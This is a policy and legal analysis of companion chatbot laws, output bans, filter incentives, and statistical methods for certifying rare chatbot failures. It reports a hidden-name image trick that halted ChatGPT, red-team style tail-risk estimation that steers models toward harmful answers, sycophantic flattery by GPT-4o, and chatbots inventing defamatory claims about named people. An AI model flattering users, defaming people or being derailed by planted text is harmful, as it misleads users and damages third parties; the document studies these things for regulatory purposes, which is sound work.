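The twelve state companion chatbot laws include some duties that an operator can always fulfil and others that it can fulfil only most of the time. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. According to Tobey and colleagues, all twelve require operators to notify users that they are talking to an AI and to have a protocol for detecting suicidal users and referring them to help. All except New York's and Rhode Island's also impose duties towards minors, and several forbid operators to let a chatbot pose as a mental health professional.

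How hard a duty is to meet depends more on what has to work for the operator to comply than on the duty's topic.

| Demand | Example | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed notice | "You are talking to an AI", on screen throughout | Ordinary interface code |
| A notice in reply to certain messages | A crisis referral, or a disclosure when the user asks whether the bot is human | A model or detector that recognises the message |
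| No output of a stated kind | No claim to be human or a licensed therapist | The model's sampled text, or a filter that judges it |
| No pattern of behaviour | No fostering of emotional dependence | A judgement about many messages together |

### Notices and claims

Ordinary software can display a fixed notice every time, whatever the model writes. The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) specify that a persistent notice must stay visible without scrolling or clicking, in type no smaller than the largest text on the interface. A device without a screen must play the notice to minors at a higher volume than the conversation. An inspector could check most of this in a few minutes. The draft also requires a disclosure whenever a user asks whether the service is human, so the operator needs software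 that can distinguish the question "are you real?" from the phrase "get real". The department's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) scheduled a public hearing from October 26, so the final text may differ.

Requiring a notice can be unlawful even when the notice is easy to show. In November 2026 NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, sued New York over a law that makes social media platforms display mental health warnings. Foster (2026) says in *NetChoice Sues New York* that the state is turning companies into its mouthpieces. A court had already blocked a similar law in Colorado, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. A required AI notice is probably easier to defend, because US courts are more lenient when the government makes a business disclose a plain, undisputed fact, and nobody disputes that a chatbot is software.

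A ban on claiming to be human is harder to obey, because the forbidden claim would appear in text the model generates by sampling. Models learn from human writing, which is full of people describing their childhoods and jobs. A companion character may also have a fictional biography, and some users ask it to stay in character. Washington and Connecticut require operators to guard against such claims to all users, not only minors. Training, instructions and filters make the claims rarer but don't rule them out. A permanent notice limits the damage, since the user can see that the claim is false. Connecticut also requires reasonable measures against any output that contradicts the notice.

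Colorado's ban on false professional claims covers doctors, lawyers, dietitians and mental health professionals. It applies to any "term, letter, or phrase" in a chatbot's advertising, interface or outputs, so on a literal reading a single "speaking as your doctor" breaks the law. The draft rules soften this by taking into account whether the operator had controls reasonably designed to prevent such output. One such control, checking the names of user-made characters against a list of words such as "therapist", is easy to build because a name is a short piece of text in a known place. A word list won't catch "with those symptoms, I'd start you on 20 milligrams", which sounds like a doctor but contains none of the listed words.

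Rules about patterns of behaviour are even harder to apply. Connecticut's list of manipulative techniques includes "excessively praising" a minor to prolong the conversation and fostering "inappropriate emotional dependence". The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* (2026) notes that the law doesn't define such dependence. One compliment is harmless, but hundreds may not be, so reviewers can't judge from a single transcript, and two careful reviewers could easily disagree.

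### Four ways to word a ban

Legislators can word a ban on an output in several ways, and the wording largely determines whether a system with a small failure rate complies. Connecticut tried two wordings in one year.

An earlier version of Connecticut's SB 5 barred operators from offering an AI companion to anyone under 18 if it was "reasonably foreseeable" that the companion "is capable of" certain interactions. Those listed in DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) include encouraging self-harm, erotic exchanges, and putting validation of the user's beliefs above factual accuracy. The Connecticut General Assembly's April summary (2026) described the bill similarly. Tobey and colleagues still described this version as Connecticut's law in September, but the governor signed a different text. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) lets an operator serve a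 user it has reason to believe is a minor only if it has taken measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent the listed conduct, which no longer includes putting validation above factual accuracy.

To compare the wordings, suppose a companion chatbot has five million conversations a month with minors and encourages self-harm in one conversation per million. Both figures are invented.

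| Wording | When the operator is in breach | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot must not encourage self-harm | About five times a month | A transcript |
| It must not be foreseeably capable of doing so | From the day it admits its first minor | A transcript, or the operator's own test results |
| The operator must take reasonable measures to prevent it | If it left out a precaution that a reasonable operator would have taken | Test records, and evidence of what else was possible |
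| Its measures must meet or exceed industry standards | If they fall short of what the industry does | A published standard, or evidence about competitors |

Every language model is literally capable of every listed interaction, because the formula that converts scores into probabilities never returns exactly zero. Operators often discard the least likely tokens before the draw, which rules out some continuations, but a harmful sentence can consist entirely of ordinary words. DLA Piper concluded that the Connecticut wording might effectively ban chatbots for minors. California Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a similar bill, AB 1064, in 2025 because its prohibitions were so broad that they could have done the same.

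The word "foreseeable" doesn't help much, and it may discourage testing. An operator that runs a million test conversations and finds one failure has documentary proof that it could foresee the next one. An operator that runs only a hundred will probably find nothing and would be harder to sue, even though the law would hold both to what a reasonable firm could foresee. A court could avoid these results by reading "capable of" as "likely to, in ordinary use". But it would then have to decide how likely is too likely, and the ban would become a performance standard with a threshold nobody would know until the court ruled.

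"Reasonable measures" changes the object of the inquiry from the answer to the operator's conduct. The Colorado draft lists what the state would look at when it judges measures against simulated emotional dependence:

- whether the operator periodically tested its safeguards with realistic scenarios involving minors
- whether the safeguards still worked after model updates and new features
- whether it monitored the service and acted on user reports
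- whether it promptly repaired the weaknesses it found

Under this wording, an operator that did all of this could have five failures a month and still comply, while one that did none of it could break the law with a single failure. The Colorado statute sets what sounds like a stricter standard for sexually explicit output, requiring "technically feasible" measures. One of the draft's seven factors is whether the operator could have substantially altered the service or not deployed it at all. Not deploying a chatbot is always feasible, so this factor would lead back to a ban if it were the only one.

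Under Connecticut's final wording, the standard an operator must meet depends on what other firms do. If every operator's safeguards fail once in a thousand conversations, an operator with the same safeguards complies. If one firm then finds a much better method, it is unclear whether the standard would rise, because the Act doesn't specify whose practice counts or who decides.

These softer wordings also make violations harder to count. California's 2025 law, SB 243, sets damages per violation and forbids an operator to run a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing suicidal content. Having no protocol is plainly a violation. If an operator has a decent protocol and the chatbot still gives a terrible answer, it's unclear whether that answer is a violation, evidence that the protocol was inadequate, or neither.

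The absolute wording remains in the exemptions. Connecticut's Act doesn't cover a chatbot inside a video game if, among other conditions, it "cannot discuss" mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. Colorado's draft exempts simple menu-based and rule-based chatbots on a similar condition. A scripted character can meet that condition because someone can read every line of the script, but a character that runs on a language model strictly speaking can't, however well the studio trains it. McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies have been trying to shape state chatbot laws so that some of their key products fall outside them.

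### Blocking too much

An operator that has to pay for forbidden answers will want a filter, and it must decide how suspicious an answer has to look before the filter blocks it. Let $q$ be the estimated probability that an answer is forbidden, $L$ the cost of letting a forbidden answer through, and $c$ the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

$$qL > (1-q)c, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > \frac{c}{c+L}$$

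If $L$ is SB 243's minimum damages of $1,000 and $c$ is one cent, the threshold is about one in 100,000, so the operator saves money by blocking an answer that is 99.99% likely to be harmless. Most violations would never lead to a claim, but if one in a hundred did, the threshold would rise only to about one in a thousand.

Forbidden answers are also rare, so most of what even a good filter blocks is harmless. Suppose 100 answers in a million are forbidden, and a filter catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It blocks 99 forbidden answers and 9,999 harmless ones. Nobody fines the operator for blocking harmless answers, and the people who wanted them may never learn what they missed. Some will be teenagers asking how to help a suicidal friend, or students writing about *Romeo and Juliet*.

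Connecticut's Act leaves operators particularly little room in responding to a minor in crisis. An operator must refer a user in crisis to help, but it must also have measures to stop a companion from offering minors mental health services, including counselling and crisis intervention, unless it meets conditions meant for purpose-built products. A cautious operator might conclude that the safest reply to a distressed 15-year-old is a phone number and nothing else. The legislators presumably wanted a warmer reply, and the "industry standards" wording leaves room for one, but a lawyer advising the operator would worry more about saying too much than too little.

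Operators can avoid output rules even more simply by setting age limits. Connecticut's Act protects an operator from its child-specific output provisions if the operator had reason to believe that the user was an adult. An operator that can't control its chatbot's output well enough can exclude children instead, so a law about what chatbots tell children may lead operators to stop children from using them.

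### Orders about named people

A legislature has to foresee whole classes of output, but a court or regulator can wait for a particular false statement and order the firm to stop making it. European cases show why these narrower orders are often harder to obey than they look.

EU data-protection law gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. In April 2024 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, complained to Austria's data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date, and that it could block answers to prompts containing the person's name, but ChatGPT would then withhold everything else about them.

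Noyb's next complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned a much worse error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen, had asked ChatGPT about his own name. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison, and it included true details such as his home town. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story. Noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model and asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model. These complaints are a campaign group's claims, not a regulator's findings, but they describe the technical problem well.

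A firm can correct a birthday in a customer database by changing one field, which an inspector can then check. A language model has no such field, because whatever produces the wrong date is spread across the weights, along with much else. The firm can retrain the model on correct examples, add an instruction, let the model look up the answer, or filter what it writes. Unless the filter blocks the person's name entirely, the only direct evidence of compliance is that the model doesn't repeat the error when asked. Even a thousand answers without the error leave some doubt, because a model that repeats it 0.3% of the time has about a 5% chance of producing them. The tester would also have to vary the wording and language of the questions, and try the model with web search turned off. The EU's accuracy principle partly allows for this difficulty, since it requires "every reasonable step" to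 correct or erase inaccurate data.

Blocking the name is the only method that is easy to verify. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". They soon found other names with the same effect. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted criminal. Another was Jonathan Turley, an American law professor about whom ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, but it didn't explain every name. It probably blocked Hood's because of his legal threat, but a similar explanation for some of the others is only a guess.

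A block of this kind satisfies a demand to stop a falsehood, but it prevents every true statement about the person and everyone who shares the name. It also creates a new weakness. Riley Goodside, a specialist in writing prompts, showed that "David Mayer" in faint type inside an image could halt a ChatGPT conversation. Anyone who wanted to keep ChatGPT from reading a document could have hidden the name in it.

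In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI at the request of Campact, a campaigning organisation. Grok, xAI's chatbot, had falsely stated on X that Campact's money came from taxpayers. The court treated the statement as xAI's own and prohibited the company from spreading it. Blocking Grok from mentioning Campact at all would prevent the false statement, but it would serve Campact poorly because the organisation depends on public attention.

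On its face, the injunction is an output rule that allows no violations, and German courts generally extend such orders to rewordings with the same core meaning. xAI therefore can't comply by filtering one sentence. It can correct the sources that Grok searches, add an instruction about Campact's funding, and check Grok's answers about Campact with a second model, but none of these guarantees that the claim will never return. However, a German court can fine a party for breaching an injunction only if the party was at fault. If the claim reappeared despite careful work, xAI could present its tests and controls in its defence, so the penalty depends on something close to whether it took reasonable measures.

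### Rules about truth

The Hamburg injunction concerns one checkable fact, while US federal policy addresses the accuracy of AI output in general. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025, directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". The FTC published a proposed policy statement on July 1, 2026.

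Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the reasoning. AI companies tell their customers, openly or by implication, that their systems aim to give users what they ask for as accurately as possible. A company that secretly steers a system towards another aim, such as an ideological one, therefore deceives its customers, which violates Section 5 of the FTC Act. A disclosure can protect the company if it is prominent and lasting enough to change what people expect. Hallucinations, the false statements that result from the technology's limits, don't count as deception, but lying about how often they happen does.

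The comment period closed on July 31, and Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) lists the FTC as processing the responses. No final version had appeared by early December.

The FTC's statement on AI bias covers claims about AI models, not statements by them, as Moriarty (2026) points out in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. In legal form, then, it isn't an output rule, and a company may give its chatbot any politics it likes as long as it doesn't misrepresent them. A small failure rate is therefore much less of a problem, because one slanted answer proves very little. But violations are hard to identify from outside, because a hallucination and a deliberate distortion can be the same sentence. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the training instructions, the system prompt, or a consistent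 lean across many matched questions. Even internal documents may not show whether a distortion was deliberate. OpenAI, for example, steered GPT-4o towards flattery, apparently without meaning to.

State attorneys general have applied deception law to a more concrete claim. Utah, Texas and Arkansas took action against Snap for describing its My AI chatbot as safe and age-appropriate. Moriarty reports that their complaints cite answers in which the chatbot offered advice on hiding alcohol and drugs from a parent. The states use these outputs as evidence that Snap's promise was false. A court still has to decide what a company promises when it calls a product that will sometimes fail "safe".

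The conflict with state law centres on Colorado. When it announced the proposal, the FTC (2026) wrote that Colorado's AI law "appears to coerce companies into altering the output" of their models to serve the state's ideology, and that federal law overrides it wherever the two conflict. The FTC was referring to Colorado's law on automated decisions, which is separate from its chatbot law. The state had already rewritten the automated decisions law by then, but the FTC objects to the new version as well. The FTC's theory is that developers who fear liability for discriminatory results will adjust their models, and that undisclosed adjustments deceive users.

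Moriarty finds this unconvincing, with good reason. A company can obey both laws by disclosing that it adjusts its model to comply with Colorado's. That leaves the FTC to argue that state law is an obstacle to the purposes of federal law, a doctrine that its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called "incoherent" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. Most of the chatbot duties look even safer from this challenge, because a company makes no false statement when it tells users they are talking to an AI or refers them to crisis services.

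### Free speech

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three digital rights groups, asked the FTC to withdraw the statement. Their technical objection is that developers have no unaltered, truthful model to return to. The later training that makes a model useful involves choosing which answers to reward, and every choice reflects somebody's judgement. Although a single sentence can be accurate or inaccurate, the groups argue that "accuracy" has no clear meaning for a model's overall behaviour, just as it has none for a search engine's ranking.

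The groups' legal objection builds on this. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to display as protected expression, and the groups argue that choices about how a model answers deserve the same protection. Users have a separate right to receive information, even if the government considers it false. The groups imagine an agency telling newspapers that readers expect the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed slant must change its editing or print a government-approved disclaimer. The FTC would probably answer, as Arnold & Porter expect, that it is policing misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment doesn't protect.

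The newspaper comparison is a strong argument against a general duty of accuracy, but a much weaker one against a rule about a particular falsehood that causes particular damage. The groups themselves accept that the FTC may pursue specific false statements tied to concrete commercial injuries. Courts also haven't settled how far chatbot output counts as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a damages suit against Character Technologies declined to hold at that stage that chatbot output is speech.

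If a model's output does count as protected speech, some state bans will be easier to defend in court than others. The Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors in 2011, but in 2025 it upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check their visitors' ages. A ban on erotic conversations with children is therefore easier to defend than a ban on praising them too much.

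### Competition as an alternative

In *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, Jiawei Zhang (2024) accepts that chatbots produce false and harmful text but doubts that banning it is the right response. Zhang argues that regulators have a long record of overreacting to new communications technologies, and that competition between information sources can address much of the problem instead. Chatbots compete with each other and with search engines, newspapers and other outlets. A user who gets a biased or false answer can find a better one elsewhere, and a chatbot that keeps giving bad answers loses users.

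Zhang concludes that mandatory content bans, licences and duties to curate training data are poorly designed for the problem and may protect large firms from competitors. Zhang makes an exception for privacy and copyright, where competition works less well. Zhang rates transparency, traceability and audits more highly because they help users compare models. Zhang also stresses that countries disagree about what is harmful. China requires generated text to uphold "core socialist values" and backs its content rules with tests that have pass marks.

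The argument is persuasive for adults who look up facts and can check them, but it is weaker for companion chatbots. Someone in a crisis isn't comparing information outlets, and a user who enjoys flattery may reward the product that flatters most, which is roughly what happened with GPT-4o's ratings. Asking a second chatbot won't always help, because competitors can share a fault, as most of the models did on one puzzle in the tests by Kelly and colleagues.

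Competition also does little for people like Holmen. A chatbot can defame someone who isn't a customer and so can't punish the company by leaving. Zhang's exception for privacy fits this problem. The same reasoning would extend the exception to false statements about named people, and perhaps to children, who don't choose products the way adults do.

### The case for output rules

Some content is illegal whoever asks for it and whatever the reason. Sexual images of children are the clearest example, and many chatbots can now generate images. It would be grotesque for a legislature to permit even a small number of these. An absolute ban treats each image as a wrong, and the law can still allow for small failure rates when it sets the penalty, for instance by requiring knowledge or fault. Over-blocking also does less harm here, because the forbidden content has no lawful version, though a filter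 will still block some medical questions and survivors' accounts. Few kinds of text are as clear-cut, since instructions for making a poison overlap with toxicology, and a description of suicide methods may come from a prevention manual. This argument therefore covers only a small part of what chatbots write.

The case for specifying outputs is broader when the rules protect children. A parent can understand "no erotic conversations with minors" but can't do much with "measures that meet or exceed industry standards". Children are badly placed to judge a product, and they may not tell anyone when it goes wrong. Some critics complain that strict wording amounts to a ban. Its supporters can reply that a firm shouldn't offer a companion to a 13-year-old if it can't stop that companion from encouraging self-harm, and that the firm should bear the burden of solving the problem first.

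How good that answer is depends on which products the law covers. DLA Piper thought the earlier Connecticut bill appeared to cover every general-purpose chatbot available to consumers. In that case, a strict ban would also have stopped teenagers from getting homework help. The signed Act covers only systems that can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions, and it exempts several kinds of educational tool. A strict ban does much less harm under a definition like that, especially if it applies only to products sold for companionship. Connecticut both narrowed the definition and softened the ban, though either change alone would have answered much of the criticism.

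The most practical argument for specifying outputs is that such laws are cheaper to enforce. To enforce a ban on an output, a state needs a transcript, which a parent, a journalist or a junior investigator can supply. To enforce a requirement to take "reasonable measures", it needs the firm's test records and someone who can judge them. A small attorney general's office may enforce the ban but never attempt to enforce the broader requirement, so a crude ban can protect more people than a refined rule that the state doesn't enforce.

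A transcript of a forbidden output doesn't show whether the operator's system fails 20 times a month or 2,000 times. A patient tester can also get a well-run system to produce a forbidden sentence. If every operator is in breach, officials choose whom to pursue, and they might choose based on size, press coverage or politics.

A state could keep most of the savings by using the transcript to open a case rather than to decide it. A verified forbidden output would oblige the operator to produce its tests, its monitoring records and its reasons for rejecting other safeguards. The Colorado draft lists all of these as factors, but it has no provision that shifts the burden of proof to the operator after a forbidden output. If it did, an operator that had never tested its safeguards would lose even if the state's only evidence was a screenshot of the output.

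## Performance standards that set a tolerated failure rate

Since a single transcript can't show how often a chatbot fails, a legislature could set a legal limit on the failure rate. A performance standard for crisis referrals might let a chatbot miss up to one referral in 10,000. In the running example, an operator with 20 misses a month would comply and one with 2,000 would not.

A tester can only estimate the true failure rate from a sample, so the law also has to specify how to draw the sample and how much uncertainty is acceptable.

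### From a rule to a test

To turn the referral rule into a performance standard, a regulator has to define five things:

1. The failure. A referral might come three messages late, or give a number that doesn't work in the user's country, and the regulator has to decide whether that counts as a miss.
2. The population of inputs. This could be every conversation with a suicidal user or only the explicit ones, and it could include or leave out conversations that have run for weeks.
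3. The tolerated rate, such as one miss in 10,000.
4. The sample, meaning how many conversations the tester draws from the population, and how.
5. The confidence required that the true rate is below the tolerated one.

The last three are tied together by a short calculation. Suppose a tester runs $n$ independent tests and sees no failures, which has a chance of $(1-p)^n$ if the true failure rate is $p$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

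$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Misses per month still possible, out of 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 600 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 0.2 |

A thousand tests without a failure are compatible with about 600 missed referrals a month. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure, and a single failure raises the upper bound on the rate from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, where $n$ is the number of tests.

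Generating three million answers is fairly inexpensive, but a person who spent one minute checking each would need 50,000 hours. A judging model is much faster, and people can review the answers it flags, but the failures it misses stay hidden. The tests also have to be independent draws from the population. Asking the same 30 questions 100,000 times each produces three million tests but reveals almost nothing about how the model answers other questions.

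### China's 90% pass mark

China already applies a numerical standard to chatbots. GB/T 45654-2025 (translated in State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. It is aimed mainly at public services that could shape opinion, which must file with the authorities. The "T" marks the standard as recommended rather than compulsory, but *China is worried AI threatens party rule* (Woo, 2025) reports that a chatbot must pass an ideological test before its public release.

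At least 90% of a model's sampled output must be free of all 31 listed risks. Eight of these come under "socialist core values" and range from inciting subversion to pornography and harmful false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven violate other people's rights, for example by harming their physical or mental health. The last two, gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, matter for services such as medical information and psychological counselling.

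The model must also refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously try to elicit illegal content, and it must answer all others. Appendix B, which the issuers label as reference material, gives the tests. The operator builds question banks, updates them at least monthly, and samples from them.

| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky content, judged by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | 90% free of all 31 risks |
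| Risky content, judged by keywords or classifiers | The same bank | 1,000 | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The last two tests work against each other, so an operator can't pass by making its model refuse everything. The questions that a general-purpose model should answer must cover topics including China's political system, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", which suggests the drafters worried that models would avoid these subjects altogether.

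A 10% failure rate would mean 20,000 missed referrals a month in the running example, but the Chinese threshold is stricter than that comparison suggests. The test questions concentrate on the listed risks, which most real conversations don't involve. The threshold also seems to apply to the model's output before filtering, so users should see far fewer failures than occur in the test.

The bigger weakness is that the 90% threshold applies to all the risks combined. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 20 on harm to physical or mental health, the category closest to suicide. A model that gave dangerous answers to all 20 and acceptable answers to everything else would score about 99%.

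Operators must repeat their in-house assessment after every "important" update to the model, and an evaluator checks that a record of each assessment exists. The standard doesn't define "important", so an operator could easily decide that a new system prompt doesn't qualify.

### Passing by luck

Appendix B compares the score on the sample with 90% and allows no margin for sampling error. Suppose a system's true pass rate is 89%, so that it should fail. On 1,000 questions it will get 890 clean answers on average, with a standard deviation of

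$$\sqrt{1000 \times 0.89 \times 0.11} \approx 9.9$$

A score of 900 is about one standard deviation above the average for a system with a true rate of 89%, so that system passes about one time in six. A system with a true rate of 91% fails about one time in eight. If the firm can draw a fresh sample after each failure, the 89% system has about a 42% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The appendix requires a pass from both the human and the automated check. This lowers the odds of passing by an amount that depends on whether the two checks use the same questions and catch the same answers.

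A regulator could reduce the risk of a substandard system passing by luck by setting the pass mark for the sample higher than the rate it wants. To be 95% confident that the true pass rate is at least 90%, it would have to require about 916 clean answers out of 1,000. Some systems that meet the 90% standard would then fail by chance, and a system would need a true rate of about 93% to pass reliably. Larger samples reduce the problem for both regulators and firms. With 10,000 questions, the pass mark for the same confidence falls to about 90.5%.

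### Evidence on enforcement

Public information about enforcement mostly covers whether firms took the test, with very little on how they scored. By the end of February 2026, 796 generative AI services had completed the filing process, according to Digital Policy Alert. In March the internet regulator in Wuxi summoned a company that had neither registered its AI application nor carried out the required safety evaluations, as reported in MLex's *AI company in China's Jiangsu summoned over registration breach as oversight tightens* (2026).

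Other enforcement has targeted content and data. According to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), a national campaign had removed more than 5.61 million items and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps by September. In December, Chinese police announced that over 60% of the AI firms they inspected had problems with the sources, labelling or use of training data, according to Sizov's Ukrainian news report *Китайська поліція виявила проблеми з даними штучного інтелекту* (2026). The police also warned firms that an application needs its own registration and safety assessment even if the underlying model already has them.

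None of these accounts includes a pass rate, and outsiders can't easily work one out. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results out by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run tests privately, but nobody outside the process can tell whether the 90% mark has ever kept a product off the market.

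An account from before the standard suggests that officials did fail some models. Euronews (2024), relaying the *Financial Times*, described a company whose model failed a first round of government testing for reasons the company didn't understand, then passed later after some guesswork. Published pass marks should make such unexplained failures less common. According to the translators' introduction to the standard, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter measures given fierce competition and rapidly changing models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the authorities have since started building a state-led safety benchmark. If every firm's models had to answer the same questions, their scores would at least be comparable.

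### Certifying a bound instead of a score

Levy and Perl proposed in April 2026 that regulators certify systems based on how often they will fail in use, which a pass mark on a bank of questions doesn't show. First, a public authority sets the highest failure probability it will tolerate, $\delta$, and the range of variation in inputs over which the system must meet it, $\varepsilon$. A statistical method then computes an upper bound on the system's real failure rate, and the authority certifies the system only if the bound is no higher than $\delta$. The developer has to repeat the test with the same two values after any material update.

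The first stage is the more valuable half of the proposal. Levy and Perl compare the tolerated failure rate $\delta$ to a speed limit. In setting one, society implicitly accepts some deaths because it also wants to travel. Choosing $\delta$ is a political decision, and they want the authority to make it in public before engineers start measuring. They write that no major regulatory framework expresses acceptable risk as a number. They overlook GB/T 45654-2025, which had been in force for five months, though its 90% is a passing score on a test and not a limit on failures in use.

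The second stage is meant to avoid the $3/n$ problem by recording how close each test came to failing. The method, RoMA, was designed for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. A tester takes an input that the model classifies correctly, makes many small random changes to it, and each time records the highest score the model gives to any wrong category. If those scores follow a bell curve, the tester can calculate how often a wrong score would cross the failure threshold, even if none did in the sample. An extension called gRoMA repeats this for many inputs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

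Levy and Perl illustrate the method with a camera system that must recognise pedestrians and brake. They take a $\delta$ of one failure per billion operating hours from aviation and divide it among glare, lens scratches and electronic noise, according to how often a car encounters each. They call this a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate for any braking system, so the example shows what a certificate would contain but not that a real system could qualify for one.

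The margin for sampling error makes that doubtful. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which for $n$ inputs and a confidence of $1-\alpha$ gives

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 images and 99% confidence, $t$ is about 4.8 percentage points, so even if every image looked perfectly safe, the tester could only certify a failure rate below 4.8%. Shrinking the margin to one in a billion would take about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ images. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative and that safe systems could be refused certificates as a result. At a margin of one in a billion, no system would get a certificate, so a practical version would need a different bound.

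Open-ended text adds further difficulties because a chatbot's reply has no list of scored alternatives, whereas the braking system has one right answer and a score for each wrong one. Engineers can also increase interference with the braking system by degrees, but there is no agreed way to measure the distance between "I want to die" and "I won't need the flat after June", so it is hard to say what $\varepsilon$ should include.

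Levy and Perl report that when researchers add random typing errors to a language model's input, the scores often don't follow a bell curve, and the formal guarantee then no longer holds. In one exhaustive comparison, the estimate was still close, at 94.44% against a true figure of 94.61%. But an error of 0.17 percentage points corresponds to 340 conversations a month in the running example, which is more than the total failures of a chatbot that fails 0.1% of the time. Their remedy is to redefine the variations until the scores follow a bell curve, for instance by swapping words for others of similar meaning. The certificate would then cover those variations but not the typing errors that users make.

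### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) directly estimated the probability $p$ that each test question would produce a harmful answer, instead of recording a single pass or fail. Most questions had a tiny probability and a few had a much larger one. The largest probabilities grew in a regular way as the number of questions increased.

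To use this pattern, Jones and colleagues converted each probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of questions that score above $\psi$, then among the highest scores

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

The method fits a straight line to the ten riskiest questions in a small test and extends it to predict the riskiest question in a much larger set.

Researchers tested the forecasting method on questions asking for instructions for dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 questions to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest question were that close. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones for a safety regulator because they understate the risk. About a third of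 the forecasts were too low, compared with nearly three quarters for a simpler method.

Under a law that counts violations, the total risk across all answers matters more than the single riskiest question. Forecasts of that total based on 1,000 questions were typically off by a factor of about 20. A developer can still learn from such a forecast that a failure it has never seen will probably appear after launch, but a regulator couldn't use it to tell whether a chatbot misses 20 referrals a month or 200.

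Small probabilities take many samples to measure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models, all much smaller than the leading commercial systems, on 313 harmful questions. When Llama 3.1 8B always took its top-scoring token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. When the researchers sampled 10,000 of its answers to each question, 74% of the questions produced at least one harmful answer. Some of that rise could come from errors by the model that judged the answers. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, those errors alone would flag about 63% of the questions. The figure for another model, Olmo 3 7B, was only 17.9%, so the judge's error rate is probably lower than that.

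Angell and colleagues then found a way to manage with fewer samples. They adjusted the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, and sampled from that version. To correct for the adjustment, they weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it:

$$\hat{Q} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of answer $x_i$ under the original model, $q$ is its probability under the unsafe version, and $h$ is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. A harmful answer that is 100 times more likely under the unsafe version than under the original counts as one hundredth of a failure. The researchers could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 with 500 samples. They would otherwise have needed 10 to 20 times as many.

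This does save work, but only for one exact question at a time. Harmless rewording sometimes changed the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a regulator would still need a large and varied set of questions. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers rarely have.

### Test questions and real users

Each of these methods gives a result for the population the tester sampled. Jones and colleagues assumed that test questions and real ones come from the same source, and didn't examine what happens when the sources differ. For companion chatbots, the difference between testing and real use is probably large, because real conversations can run far longer than a test.

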